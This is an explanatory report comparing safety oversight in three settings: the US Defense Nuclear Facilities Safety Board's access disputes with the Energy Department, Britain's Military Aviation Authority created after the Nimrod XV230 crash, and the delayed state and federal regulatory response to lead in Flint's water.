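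The most unusual change was the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988. The Chernobyl accident had made people worry about nuclear safety, and reports of contamination at the weapons plants had made them distrust the Department of Energy. Congress mostly agreed that the plants needed outside scrutiny but disagreed about how much power an outside body should have. Some policymakers feared that a full regulator would cause so much delay and expense that it amounted to "unilateral disarmament". As a compromise, Congress set up a board of five technical experts who could advise the Energy Secretary but not give orders.

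### How a Board recommendation works

The Board's staff inspect sites, read safety documents, and settle most concerns informally. For the most serious ones, the Board can issue a formal recommendation, which the Secretary must answer in public.

1. The Board sends a draft to the Secretary, who has 30 days to comment.
2. The Board publishes the final recommendation and invites public comments.
3. The Secretary has 45 days, which he can ask to extend, to accept or reject it in whole or in part.
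4. If he rejects any of it, the Board can reaffirm or revise its advice. The Secretary then makes a final decision and explains it to Congress.
5. If he accepts, he has 90 days to produce a plan and normally a year to carry it out. If he can't, he has to tell Congress why.

If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat, its recommendation also goes to the President, who makes the decision.

The table compares the Board's powers with those of the NRC and of Washington state.

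| | NRC at a commercial reactor | Safety Board at a weapons site | Washington state at Hanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a licence or permit | Yes | No | Yes, for hazardous waste |
| Order a repair | Yes | No | Yes, for hazardous waste |
| Fine the operator | Yes | No | Yes |
| Demand information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish its findings | Yes | Yes, unless secret or privileged | Yes |

The Board also has no authority over naval reactors, the transport of nuclear weapons or the safety of their design. It can issue subpoenas, but it would need a court to enforce one against the Energy Department, and the Justice Department's objection to lawsuits between agencies would probably make that difficult.

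Energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation in the Board's first twenty years. Offenhauer takes this as evidence that the Board's powers were enough to force action, although the Board commissioned her history. Accepting a recommendation also did not guarantee that the department would carry it out. In 2012 the Board recommended that the department decontaminate a building at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where a fire could have exposed more than 1,000 workers to radiation thousands of times above the annual limits. The problem was still unresolved six years later, according to ProPublica's *Nuclear safety board slams energy department plan to weaken oversight* (2018). The department later rejected outright a 2019 recommendation about the same site's tritium plants.

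### Hanford's Tri-Party Agreement

Washington state has a much stronger position at Hanford. In May 1989 the Energy Department, EPA and the state's Department of Ecology signed the Tri-Party Agreement, which sets binding deadlines for hundreds of tasks, such as emptying a tank or treating groundwater. The Energy Department has to ask the regulators to move a deadline, and they can refuse. In a dispute about hazardous waste, the head of the Department of Ecology decides, and the Energy Department can appeal.

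The state has used these powers. It sued the department in 2008 over missed deadlines for the waste tanks, and a 2010 consent decree set new deadlines overseen by a federal judge. In January 2020 it fined the department about $1 million for restricting access to clean-up data. The Safety Board cannot fine the department for withholding information.

Work under the agreement has been slow. In 1989 the parties expected the clean-up to take about thirty years and planned to begin turning tank waste into glass in 1999, but the glass plant did not begin treating waste until October 2025. Congress decides how much money Hanford gets each year, and the plant proved very hard to design. The state also has no authority over waste that is only radioactive, because the Atomic Energy Act leaves its regulation to the federal government. The state can regulate the tank waste only because it is mixed with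 toxic chemicals.

### The argument over external regulation

In January 1995 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary asked an advisory committee whether outside agencies should regulate the department's nuclear safety. That December the committee recommended outside regulation at nearly every site. It found that the department relied on a confusing set of internal orders and had lost the public's trust. It proposed that either the NRC or a strengthened Safety Board should enforce nuclear safety, and that OSHA should cover ordinary workplace hazards. A year later O'Leary backed transferring nuclear safety regulation to the NRC over about ten years.

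Her successor, Federico Peña, wanted to test the idea first. In 1998 and 1999 NRC staff studied how they would regulate the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California, a radiochemistry building at Oak Ridge and a basin of spent fuel at Savannah River. The NRC concluded that it could regulate them with few changes to the buildings. The department put more weight on the cost and on unsettled questions, such as whether it or its contractor should hold the licence. In 1999 the next Secretary, Bill Richardson, dropped the plan. None of the pilot facilities made weapons, so the pilots could not show whether the NRC could regulate a plutonium plant.

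The Safety Board also opposed external regulation, telling Congress in 1998 that it would cost a great deal and add little safety. Many weapons buildings were decades old, and a licensing system designed for commercial reactors could have required expensive upgrades or long arguments over exemptions. The Board also worried that a regulator with the power to stop work could delay urgent defence tasks, and it said it already provided independent oversight of the sites. A transfer to the NRC might have abolished the Board, so it had an interest in the outcome.

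The best evidence against the Board's view comes from two uranium enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio. The government built them in the 1950s to make uranium for weapons. Congress later moved them into a separate corporation, and the NRC took over their safety regulation in 1997. It certified the plants with schedules that gave them time to make upgrades, and both kept running. But by then they made fuel for power stations, so no urgent defence work was at stake. Moving weapons sites to the NRC might also do less to separate the regulator from the operator now. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that an Energy Department lawyer told a meeting in 2025 to assume the NRC would do whatever the department told it.

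### The audits of 2008 and 2020

With external regulation no longer under consideration, safety at the weapons sites depended on the department's own inspectors and the Board's advice. GAO examined both.

In 2008 GAO found that the department's oversight office fell short on independence, expertise, inspections, enforcement and public access to its findings. The office had no staff at the sites and no role in approving each facility's safety basis, the analysis of what could go wrong there and which controls would prevent it. It left long gaps between inspections and did not routinely check that sites had fixed the problems it found. Some violations recurred despite fines. GAO suggested that Congress consider external regulation if the department did not improve the office.

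In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which gave its staff new instructions for dealing with the Board. The Deputy Secretary said the old manual had blurred the line between the department, which owned and regulated the sites, and the Board, which was an outside adviser. Its chairman complained that the order restricted the Board's access to information and people, and purported to exempt workers on the sites from the Board's oversight.

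GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) largely agreed with the Board. It found that the order contained restrictions that were not in the law, and that it conflicted with a long-standing practice of letting the Board's staff attend certain meetings at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. By the time the report came out, Congress had amended the law in December 2019 to confirm the Board's access, and the department had replaced the order in June 2020. GAO still worried that the department could use the Secretary's limited power to deny access more broadly than before, so it recommended a written agreement between the department and the Board.

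The Department of Energy and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board signed an agreement in February 2022. The department refused no requests from the Board in 2021 or the first half of 2022, according to Weapons Complex Monitor. The agreement worked while the department's leaders supported it, but it gave the Board no power to penalise a breach.

### The Board without a quorum

The Board needs three members for a quorum and has not had one since January 2025. It told Congress that the department still denied none of its access requests in the first half of that year (DNFSB, 2025). In October 2025 the Board fell to a single member, Patricia Lee. Malone reported in *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction* that it would lose its power to issue recommendations by January 2026 unless the administration appointed more members.

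Requests began to go unanswered that autumn, especially at sites belonging to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that makes weapons. In early 2026 the NNSA also withdrew access the Board's staff had had for years. It stopped sending them reports from the Nevada site where it runs underground experiments, closed the site's databases to them and barred them from a regular safety call.

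On 10 March 2026 two senior officials, James McConnell of the NNSA and Gregory Sosson of the department's clean-up office, sent a memorandum to every field office. In it they told staff not to answer any request that might fall outside the Board's authority and to refer it to headquarters and the lawyers. The Board published the memorandum with a rebuttal in April (DNFSB, 2026).

| Dispute | The department's reason | The Board's reply |
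|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the Board may see | The Board only advises, and the department must keep it within its legal limits | The law gives access to whatever "the Board considers necessary"; the Secretary may refuse only a person without clearance or a need to know |
| Drafts of safety rules | The Board may review only current standards, and drafts are privileged | Congress barred the Board from publishing such material in 2019, which assumes that the Board receives it |
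| Nuclear weapons | The law excludes weapon safety from the Board's functions | The next sentence of the law gives the Board any weapons information it needs for its other work |

The Board has the better argument on drafts, since Congress settled almost the same dispute in 2019. The dispute over the weapons exclusion is harder to settle. The Board accepts that it doesn't oversee weapon design, but says its remit includes the safety of workers who assemble and dismantle the weapons, and the two overlap at Pantex. The department is right that some reports from the Nevada site cover buildings outside the Board's remit, but when its staff black out those parts, the operator decides what its overseer can see. Some officials also cited the Board's lack of a quorum, and the Board replied that the duty to cooperate with it doesn't depend on having one.

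In July DNFSB (2026) told Congress that the Board was facing the most significant access problems in its history. It counted eight explicit refusals in six months and treated other long-overdue requests as refusals too. One blocked review concerned the electrical testers that Pantex uses on nuclear explosives, where stray current could be dangerous. The NNSA supported two meetings and then stopped, saying it needed to check whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction. The NNSA also approved permanent exemptions from the safety-basis rules for two Pantex projects and refused to show the Board the technical reviews behind them, which it called "intended strictly for internal purposes". The Secretary had not answered the Board's April letter.

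The department was loosening its own rules at the same time. In 2026 it relaxed some standards, including radiation exposure limits, according to a Seattle Times report quoted in SRS Watch's *DOE’s Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026). It also cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total, from its safety orders for a group of experimental commercial reactors. Those orders don't cover weapons sites, but NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) found that the department had given them to the companies it was regulating without making them public. It published them in February, after the report. The department said that removing unnecessary rules would increase innovation "without jeopardizing safety".

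The department also has fewer people to enforce whatever rules remain. Citing a GAO audit, Cary reported that its federal staff at Hanford fell from 305 to 209 in a year, a drop of nearly a third, although the article's headline figure is 37 per cent. Across the NNSA, federal staff fell from 1,991 to 1,755 while its workload was the highest since the Cold War, according to Defense Daily's *GAO*. DNFSB (2026) noted in another letter that during the government shutdown at the start of the 2026 budget year, the NNSA sent most of its federal employees home while its contractors continued nuclear work.

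In 2026 the department also remade the Hanford Advisory Board, through which tribes, unions, local governments and environmental groups had advised it and its regulators for more than thirty years. The White House will now pick 20 members from 25 applicants, instead of interest groups choosing their own representatives, and the board will no longer advise EPA or the state. The department said the change would empower the people who live and work closest to Hanford. The outgoing chairwoman, Susan Coleman, supported it because the old board worked by consensus, which let a few members block any advice on treating tank waste. The state objected that the department had abandoned an agreement between them without consulting anyone. The state keeps its deadlines and its right to sue, which the department can't change by itself.

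On 28 October 2026 a fire broke out at the Savannah River National Laboratory. According to Savannah River Site (2026), officials declared a Site Area Emergency, the middle of the department's three emergency levels, and ended it about four hours later. Commander (2026) wrote that night in *Savannah River Nuclear Site Fire* that officials had reported no detectable contamination. SRS Watch, a campaign group, says that the fire released radioactive material and that the Safety Board had warned about fire suppression at the laboratory. In late November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Board still could not see everything it had asked for in Nevada. Unless the President appoints more members, the Board probably can't issue a formal recommendation about either site.

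## Building an independent regulator inside a ministry after the Nimrod XV230 crash

The American Safety Board sits outside the Energy Department and can only advise it. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) is part of the Ministry of Defence, which flies the country's military aircraft, but the MAA has the power to ground them. The ministry created it in 2010, after a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and an independent review blamed both the ministry's safety work and its contractors.

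### How the aircraft caught fire

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. XV230 was the first to enter RAF service, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it had just refuelled from a tanker aircraft over southern Afghanistan when a fire broke out. All 14 people on board died.

Three design decisions over twenty years had brought fuel and heat together. In about 1969 the manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted a cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried air at around 400°C from running engines to start the others. The duct ran through the No. 7 tank dry bay, a space next to one of the fuel tanks. In about 1979 British Aerospace connected the duct to an extra air-conditioning unit, the supplementary conditioning pack, so hot air flowed through it for much longer on each flight. In about 1989 the company fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment.

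During refuelling, a tank could overflow through a relief valve. The fuel then ran back along the aircraft, collected in the dry bay and touched an uninsulated part of the duct. According to SPE, a petroleum engineers' society, the resulting fire boiled the fuel in the tank after about five minutes, the tank ruptured, and the aircraft broke up about six minutes after the first warning. Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry audience that the crew could not reach the bay and that it had no automatic extinguisher.

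The source of the fuel is less certain than the source of the heat. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review, thought an overflow was the most likely source, followed by a leaking pipe coupling. BAE Systems, British Aerospace's successor, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Either source would have put fuel next to the same hot duct, which the ministry should already have identified as a danger.

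### A safety case that nobody checked

Since September 2002 the ministry's regulations had required a safety case for every military aircraft. To write a safety case, engineers list everything that could cause a catastrophe, judge how likely and severe each hazard is, and give evidence that the controls are good enough. Someone independent then checks the argument before the operator relies on it.

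The Nimrod's safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems did the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a company formed from the ministry's research laboratories, acted as independent adviser.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009) was Haddon-Cave's report on what went wrong. According to its executive summary, republished by a training company as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open", with work still to do, and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was both Open and Unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, the company deliberately did not tell the project team how many hazards it had left Open or Unclassified.

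The project team did not read the reports carefully enough to notice. It had given the job to a fairly junior person, and it later rated H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, the same kind of duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

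Three organisations took part, but none was a real check on the others. The project team was the customer of both companies and had to keep the aircraft flying. An adviser in QinetiQ's position could lose future work by delaying the job, and no regulator outside the project had to approve the result.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became paperwork. The flying record did not justify this complacency. Some of those flights took place before the permanent refuelling equipment was fitted in 1989, so they could not show that the aircraft was safe with it. Fuel leaks also rose from about 10 a year in 1983 to about 40 in 2006, although the RAF had fewer Nimrods by then, and nobody monitored the trend.

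Haddon-Cave put much of the blame on reorganisation and cost cutting. After a defence review in 1998, the organisation that supported aircraft in service had to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years. Its managers concentrated on financial targets, and successive mergers broke up the old system for checking airworthiness. A 1998 report on the Nimrod had warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. The RAF would probably have retired XV230 before the crash in September 2006 if the Nimrod's replacement had not been delayed.

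The review's summary criticised ten individuals by job title: three at BAE Systems, three on the project team, two at QinetiQ, and two heads of the ministry's logistics organisation. The review had no statutory powers and sat in ministry offices with some ministry staff, but Pennington thought its conclusions left no doubt about its independence. Campaigners disagree, and the web page *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* argues that Haddon-Cave ignored audits showing that the ministry had been running down airworthiness since before 1998. If they are right, the cuts of 1998 to 2006 explain less of the failure, and the case for a check outside the project teams is stronger.

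Nobody outside the ministry could have grounded the aircraft. The coroner who investigated the deaths could only make recommendations. In 2008 he recommended grounding the fleet until certain repairs were made, but the ministry kept it flying. Haddon-Cave later said the coroner had misunderstood the legal test for acceptable risk.

### What the ministry built

Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority with control over a new set of rules. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) began work on 1 April 2010, just after the RAF retired the Nimrod MR2, so it never regulated the type that led to its creation. By 2014 it had about 250 staff, 60 per cent of them military, according to Atherton's *The UK Military Aviation Authority (MAA)* (2014).

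The MAA writes a single set of regulations covering flying, air traffic control, maintenance and design. It certifies new types of aircraft, approves the companies that design and maintain them, and audits squadrons and contractors. If a contractor or unit falls short, the MAA can withhold or suspend an approval, order improvements, or issue a prohibit notice that stops the activity.

Its rules also require named duty holders, commanders who are personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. There are three levels. In the RAF, the delivery duty holder is usually a station commander, the operating duty holder an air vice-marshal, and the senior duty holder the head of the service. Each must show that the risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing it further would take far more resources than the added safety would justify. A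 station commander who can't show this must stop the flying or refer the decision to a higher duty holder.

On the Nimrod, the project team rated H73 as tolerable without properly involving the people who flew the aircraft. Under the new rules, a commander responsible for the crews would have had to accept that risk personally. He would have had a reason to ask how BAE had assessed it, and the authority to stop flights if nobody could tell him.

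A duty holder is still responsible for things he does not control. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026) reports that ageing equipment and neglected buildings limit how well RAF duty holders can manage risk, and that duty holders rely on other organisations for repairs. Naming one person helps more when the remedy is to stop flying than when it is a new hangar that another organisation has to fund.

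### Who controls the regulator

The Ministry of Defence's *MAA Charter* established the MAA as "independent and autonomous" but kept it within the ministry. Under the charter, the Defence Secretary appointed the MAA's head, who reported to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. In April 2015 the ministry combined the MAA with its regulators for land, sea, nuclear, explosives and fire safety in the Defence Safety Authority (DSA), which investigated the Brecon Beacons march. The DSA's first head was directly accountable to the Defence Secretary, according to the ministry's *Formation of Defence Safety Authority (DSA)*.

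The Ministry of Defence's *Charter for the Defence Safety Authority* (2023) put a civil servant back in between. The table shows the arrangements under this charter.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who can be head? | A military officer of three-star rank, such as an air marshal |
| Who approves the appointment? | The Defence Secretary |
| Whom does the head report to? | The Defence Secretary, through the Second Permanent Secretary |
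| Who pays? | The ministry, which must provide "sufficient resources" |
| Who hears appeals against enforcement? | A process set up by the head of the DSA |
| Who chairs the board? | The head of the DSA |
| Who can change the charter? | The Defence Secretary |

The head can also go straight to the Defence Secretary if normal channels aren't dealing with a concern. The ministry promises that the DSA will not face "undue" financial, political or operational pressure, but doesn't define how much pressure is acceptable. The charter neither allows nor forbids a minister to cancel a regulator's notice. The DSA's powers come from the minister's signature rather than an Act of Parliament, so a minister who disliked a decision could rewrite them. The main protection is probably political, because a minister who overruled a grounding would have to explain it if the aircraft then crashed.

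The head's rank is another weakness. An air marshal regulates service chiefs who outrank him, and he may want another post in the forces afterwards. The DSA also investigates accidents, so its head would normally convene the inquiry even if one of its own regulators had missed a problem.

### Has flying become safer?

No available series compares military accident rates before and after 2010 on the same basis, and even a good one might not show whether the MAA reduced accidents. Crashes like XV230's are rare. If a technical failure destroyed a large crewed aircraft once every 20 years on average, there would be a 45 per cent chance (*e*^(−16/20)) of none in the 16 years since 2010, even if the MAA had made no difference. The RAF also has fewer aircraft now, and British forces no longer fly combat missions over Afghanistan.

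There is better evidence that the system can stop aircraft flying. In April 2014 the RAF grounded the air cadets' 146 gliders because it could not be sure they were airworthy. In 2016 ministers decided to bring back only a smaller fleet. In the year to March 2026, according to the Defence Safety Authority, the MAA issued a prohibit notice that halted all crewed flying at one unit and served improvement notices over poor checking by higher commands. An outside body that could only advise would have had to persuade commanders to stop flying.

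But gliders and a single unit are fairly easy to ground. Neither case shows that the MAA would stop an aircraft the government badly needed in a war, as it needed the Nimrod in 2006.

Serious accidents have also happened under the MAA. In July 2012 two Tornado jets collided over the Moray Firth, killing three airmen. Neither had a collision-warning system, which the ministry had repeatedly delayed buying. Most aviation duty holders still put mid-air collision among their five greatest risks in 2026, partly because civilian drones have multiplied.

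In November 2021 an F-35B crashed on take-off from the carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth* after somebody left a protective cover in its air intake, and the pilot ejected. Aerossurance's *The Loss of RAF F-35B ZM152* (2023) calls this an organisational accident, in which asking who left the cover there misses why nobody noticed it. Haddon-Cave made a similar argument about XV230. The MAA's rules did not prevent a simple mistake on a crowded ship, but the inquiry's findings were at least public.

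### Ajax, the Army's comparison case

The DSA also has a land regulator, under the same charter and head as the MAA. This regulator did not prevent the Army's new Ajax armoured vehicles from harming the soldiers who tested them. General Dynamics won a contract in 2014 to deliver 589 vehicles, with the first in service by 2017. The Army halted trials after crews reported hearing loss and other effects of noise and vibration. In December 2021 the ministry told Parliament that 17 people who had worked on Ajax were still seeing specialists about their hearing and balance.

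A 2023 review by the barrister Clive Sheldon found that senior officials had too easily dismissed warnings from people on the "shopfloor", Civil Service World reported. A 2020 target date for declaring the Ajax vehicle ready had added to the pressure. Sheldon found errors of judgement but no misconduct, according to the BBC's *Systemic failures found in MoD Ajax vehicle review*.

Luke Pollard, the defence minister, declared Ajax ready for its first operations in early November 2025, after senior staff told him it was "demonstrably safe", according to the UK Defence Journal's *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures*. On 22 November, 35 soldiers in 23 vehicles fell ill during an exercise on Salisbury Plain, some vomiting or shaking. Pollard himself stopped training with Ajax, and in December he also stopped the trials after another soldier was hurt, as Markson (2026) reported in *‘Angry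 is an understatement’*. In January he withdrew the declaration and announced that the official in charge of the programme was no longer in the post.

The DSA contributed after the injuries, when its accident investigators found that the programme had not passed safety problems high enough up the ministry. Pollard (2026) confirmed in *Ajax Vehicles* that the ministry does not publish the investigators' initial reports.

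The cause of the soldiers' illness is still disputed. Pollard (2026) told Parliament in April that Army investigators had found no single cause. Noise and vibration were below the legal limits, and the investigators pointed to loose bolts, wrong track tension, cold and poor air quality. A panel of 51 experts agreed that Ajax was safe if crews operated and maintained it within its limits. A general had told MPs much the same in March, adding that crews might have to check the tracks every time they stopped. The chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee called this "an insult to intelligence", according to Dartford's *MPs question if Army’s £6.3 billion Ajax armoured vehicle will ever be*. His objection is fair, because a safety case has to cover how people will really use the equipment.

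Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's major projects authority, published his review of the Army's Ajax vehicle programme on 30 November 2026. He called its safety culture "outdated and immature" and found that the ministry had declared Ajax ready too soon, according to LBC's *Troubled Ajax Army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*. Lynch's article of the same title (2026) reported that soldiers had felt like "crash test dummies". Simcock found no evidence that leaders knowingly hid safety concerns from ministers, and blamed optimism and poor listening, according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026). The government is keeping the vehicle and adding £2.2 billion, which brings the cost to £8.5 billion.

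The Greek news site Newsbomb reports in *Τι αποκαλύπτει νέα έκθεση-κόλαφος για τα βρετανικά τεθωρακισμένα οχήματα Ajax* that Simcock found the ministry had declared Ajax ready without the approval of the commander of Britain's land forces, who had warned that it was not. In aviation, the equivalent commander would be a duty holder, and the aircraft should not fly until he accepts the risk.

Independent certification is also much less developed on land. In 2026 the Defence Safety Authority gave the Army's certification its lowest grade, "unsatisfactory", because of immature procedures and long-standing shortages of money and staff. It rated overall safety "limited" for the Army and "moderate", one grade higher, for the RAF. This suggests that a charter and a three-star head are not enough, and that the MAA's advantage comes from the approvals an aircraft needs before anyone may fly it. Aviation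 had other advantages too, including a long habit of reporting mistakes, and an aircraft fire is much harder to ignore than gradual hearing loss.

### Reorganisation again

The ministry began another large reorganisation in 2025, and its new operating model took effect on 1 April 2026. The plans include changes to duty holding. The DSA warned that the existing arrangements had developed through accidents and inquiries, and that the ministry should change them only with clear evidence and defined accountability. It also reported that the ministry's safety committee had taken little collective action on the DSA's previous annual report.

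Some problems remain unfixed long after the DSA takes enforcement action. It started the year with 35 enforcement actions open, added 20 and closed 11, leaving 44. Many concern fuel and gas installations, where repairs take years to design and fund. One improvement notice, on the Navy's support ships, has been open since 2021. The DSA did better with recommendations from accident investigations, where the number outstanding fell from 467 to 394.

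It also found that parts of the ministry treat committees and paperwork as proof that they have controlled a risk, and that some of the Army's safety checks had become "overly checklist-driven". Haddon-Cave had described the Nimrod safety case in similar terms.

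## Getting higher levels of government to act: the Flint water crisis

Unlike the Nimrod, the water utility in Flint, Michigan, had two outside regulators, and each had the legal power to stop the lead contamination that began there in April 2014. The state took nearly 16 months to order a remedy, and EPA took nearly 21.

### The chain of authority

Flint's water utility served nearly 100,000 people and normally answered to the mayor and council. But from late 2011 to April 2015, the state ran the city through emergency managers, appointees who make decisions in place of elected officials when a city is in severe financial trouble. Michigan's Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) had held primacy over drinking water since 1978, so it enforced the federal rules in Flint. EPA's Chicago office, Region 5, oversaw MDEQ.

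EPA keeps powers of its own even when a state has primacy. Section 1431 of the Safe Drinking Water Act lets EPA issue orders or go to court when contamination may pose an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health and state and local authorities "have not acted" to protect people.

Governor Rick Snyder's administration chose the emergency managers who ran Flint's water utility, and Snyder appointed the head of the Michigan Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ), which regulated it. MDEQ did not own the utility, so this was external regulation, but an MDEQ official who challenged an emergency manager was challenging another part of the same administration. The Flint Water Advisory Task Force, whose five members Snyder had appointed, held the state accountable for what the managers did in its *Final Report* (Davis, Kolb et al., 2016).

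### How lead got into the water

Flint had bought treated Lake Huron water from Detroit since 1967. To save money, the emergency managers decided to treat water from the Flint River until a new regional supplier was ready in 2016. Eight days before the switch, the treatment plant's water quality manager told MDEQ that distributing river water in the next couple of weeks would be against his direction. The city switched on 25 April 2014.

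Detroit had treated its water with orthophosphate, which reacts with lead to form a thin, barely soluble crust inside the pipes. The river water contained much more chloride than Detroit's, which speeds up corrosion, and Flint added no orthophosphate. The crust broke down, and lead entered the water from solder, fittings and the service lines that connect houses to the mains. Water could therefore leave the plant almost free of lead and still be dangerous at the tap. In May 2014, an MDEQ employee told Region 5 about the switch and supplied reassuring lead figures, but they were for water leaving the plant.

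Corrosion in the iron mains also used up the chlorine that kills bacteria. Flint's water exceeded the bacteria limits in August 2014, and the city added more chlorine. In December the water exceeded the limit for trihalomethanes, which chlorine produces. By then General Motors had stopped using the water because it was corroding car parts, according to the Michigan Civil Rights Commission's *MCRC Executive Summary*.

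Federal rules required a city of Flint's size to keep controlling corrosion when it changed its water source, and required the state to approve the change beforehand. MDEQ instead treated Flint as a new system, which could first test its water for two six-month periods to find out whether it needed treatment. Even under that interpretation, Flint's lead level had to stay at or below 5 parts per billion, and the result of the first round was 6. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis* (2018), MDEQ responded by asking for the second round, and the result was 11.

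In January 2015 Detroit offered to reconnect Flint to its water system and waive a $4 million fee, and the city, still under an emergency manager, declined. In March the council voted 7–1 to return to Detroit water, but the manager, whom residents could not vote out, overrode it.

### Tests that missed the lead

The federal rule requires a city to act if lead exceeds 15 parts per billion in the water of more than 10 per cent of sampled homes. In a round of 70 homes, seven can have any amount of lead without triggering the rule, so the result depends heavily on which homes the city picks and how residents fill the bottles.

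Flint was supposed to sample homes with lead service lines, but it had no accurate list of them. It told residents to run the tap before sampling, which flushed away water that had been sitting in the pipes. MDEQ also had the city drop two high readings from the second round, saying the sites did not qualify. With them included, the result would have exceeded the federal action level of 15 parts per billion.

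One of those readings came from LeeAnne Walters's home. Her tap water had tested at 104 parts per billion in February 2015 and 397 in March. The city and MDEQ blamed her plumbing, although her indoor pipes were plastic, and she called EPA.

### From the warning to the order

Miguel Del Toral, a drinking water specialist at Region 5, asked MDEQ in February what Flint was doing about corrosion. An MDEQ manager replied that the city had an optimised control programme. On 24 April another employee admitted that it had none.

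Del Toral's interim report of 24 June described high lead levels in Flint homes, the missing treatment and the risk to health. Walters received a copy, and it reached the press. Susan Hedman, who ran Region 5, told the mayor that it was too early to draw conclusions from a draft, and on 9 July he assured residents that the water was safe. According to Grist, Hedman tried to suppress Del Toral's findings. Hedman told the Inspector General's auditors that her staff had not made clear to her how serious the problem was.

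Outside researchers then did the testing that the regulators had not. In August and September a team led by Marc Edwards of Virginia Tech found lead above 15 parts per billion in the water of 43 homes, above 100 in seven and above 1,000 in one. The residents had volunteered, so the sample was not random, but the results were much harder to dismiss than those from one woman's tap. On 24 September Mona Hanna-Attisha, a local paediatrician, announced that more children had high levels of lead in their blood. The state confirmed her analysis a week later, and Flint returned to Detroit water on 16 October. The damaged pipes kept releasing lead, and the city's lead level did not fall below 15 parts per billion until late 2016.

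EPA's enforcement office in Washington first received a formal briefing in September 2015 and recommended an emergency order. Region 5 refused because the state was already acting, and headquarters deferred to the region. EPA Administrator Gina McCarthy had the enforcement office issue the order on 21 January 2016. Hedman announced her resignation the same day, according to Government Executive's *IG Faults EPA for Not Intervening Seven Months Sooner* (2016).

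### How much harm the water did

Hanna-Attisha compared lead levels in the blood of children under five before and after the switch. In the peer-reviewed version of her study, the share with at least 5 micrograms per decilitre rose from 2.4 to 4.9 per cent, and from 4.0 to 10.6 per cent in the neighbourhoods with the most lead in the water. A federal analysis that adjusted for age, race and season estimated that the odds of a child reaching the 5-microgram level rose by 46 per cent.

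In 2018 Hernán Gómez and colleagues objected to describing Flint's children as poisoned. They found that average blood lead rose only from 1.19 to 1.30 micrograms per deciliter around the time the city switched its water source, which was within the range of earlier fluctuations, and that it had been 2.33 in 2006. This is compatible with a larger rise in the share of children over a threshold, because a small rise in the average can push many more children over it. Blood tests may also have missed the babies most at risk. Infants fed formula mixed with tap water drink the most for their size, but doctors usually test children at ages one and two.

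The state counted 90 cases of Legionnaires' disease and 12 deaths in 2014 and 2015 in Genesee County, which includes Flint. The county health department suspected a link to the water in October 2014, and Region 5 knew about the rise in cases by March 2015. Snyder told the public about the cases in January 2016.

Scientists disagree about how many of these cases the river water caused. Sammy Zahran and colleagues attributed about 80 per cent to the switch, largely because of low chlorine. Another team found that the sources were one hospital, cooling towers and the city's water. Many of the patients had been in that hospital before they fell ill, but it also used Flint water, so the explanations overlap.

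### Why each body held back

Davis and Kolb's task force put most of the blame on MDEQ. Its members could not compel testimony, and they were investigating Governor Snyder, who had appointed them, so their criticism of the state is more credible than praise would have been. Bridge Michigan reported that they rejected Snyder's claim that every level of government had failed, because it implied equal blame. MDEQ had the legal power to prevent the crisis, as the Network for Public Health Law's *Learning from the Flint Water Crisis* (2020) also concluded.

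MDEQ said it had misread the rule. That accounts for its conduct in the first months, but not for its statement that Flint had a corrosion control programme, or for its efforts to discredit people who raised concerns. In May 2015 it also argued that a corrosion study would have little value because Flint would change its water source again in a year. The governor's office relied on MDEQ's assurances until October 2015, although some of Snyder's senior staff had suggested changing course.

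The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2016) concluded that by June 2015 Region 5 had the information it needed to act. The Inspector General's 2018 report compared Region 5's powers with what the region did.

| Power | What Region 5 did |
|---|---|
| Demand information | Used it |
| Put conditions on Michigan's grant | Did not use it |
| Order the city to comply if the state does not act | Did not use it |
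| Impose its own corrosion treatment | Did not use it |
| Issue an emergency order | Did not use it; headquarters did in January 2016 |
| Revoke primacy | Did not use it |

Some of these powers are hard to use because they have drawbacks that an order to one city does not. If EPA revoked Michigan's primacy, it would have to supervise more than 11,000 water systems itself. Cutting the grant, about $4.2 million a year, would weaken the state's inspectors.

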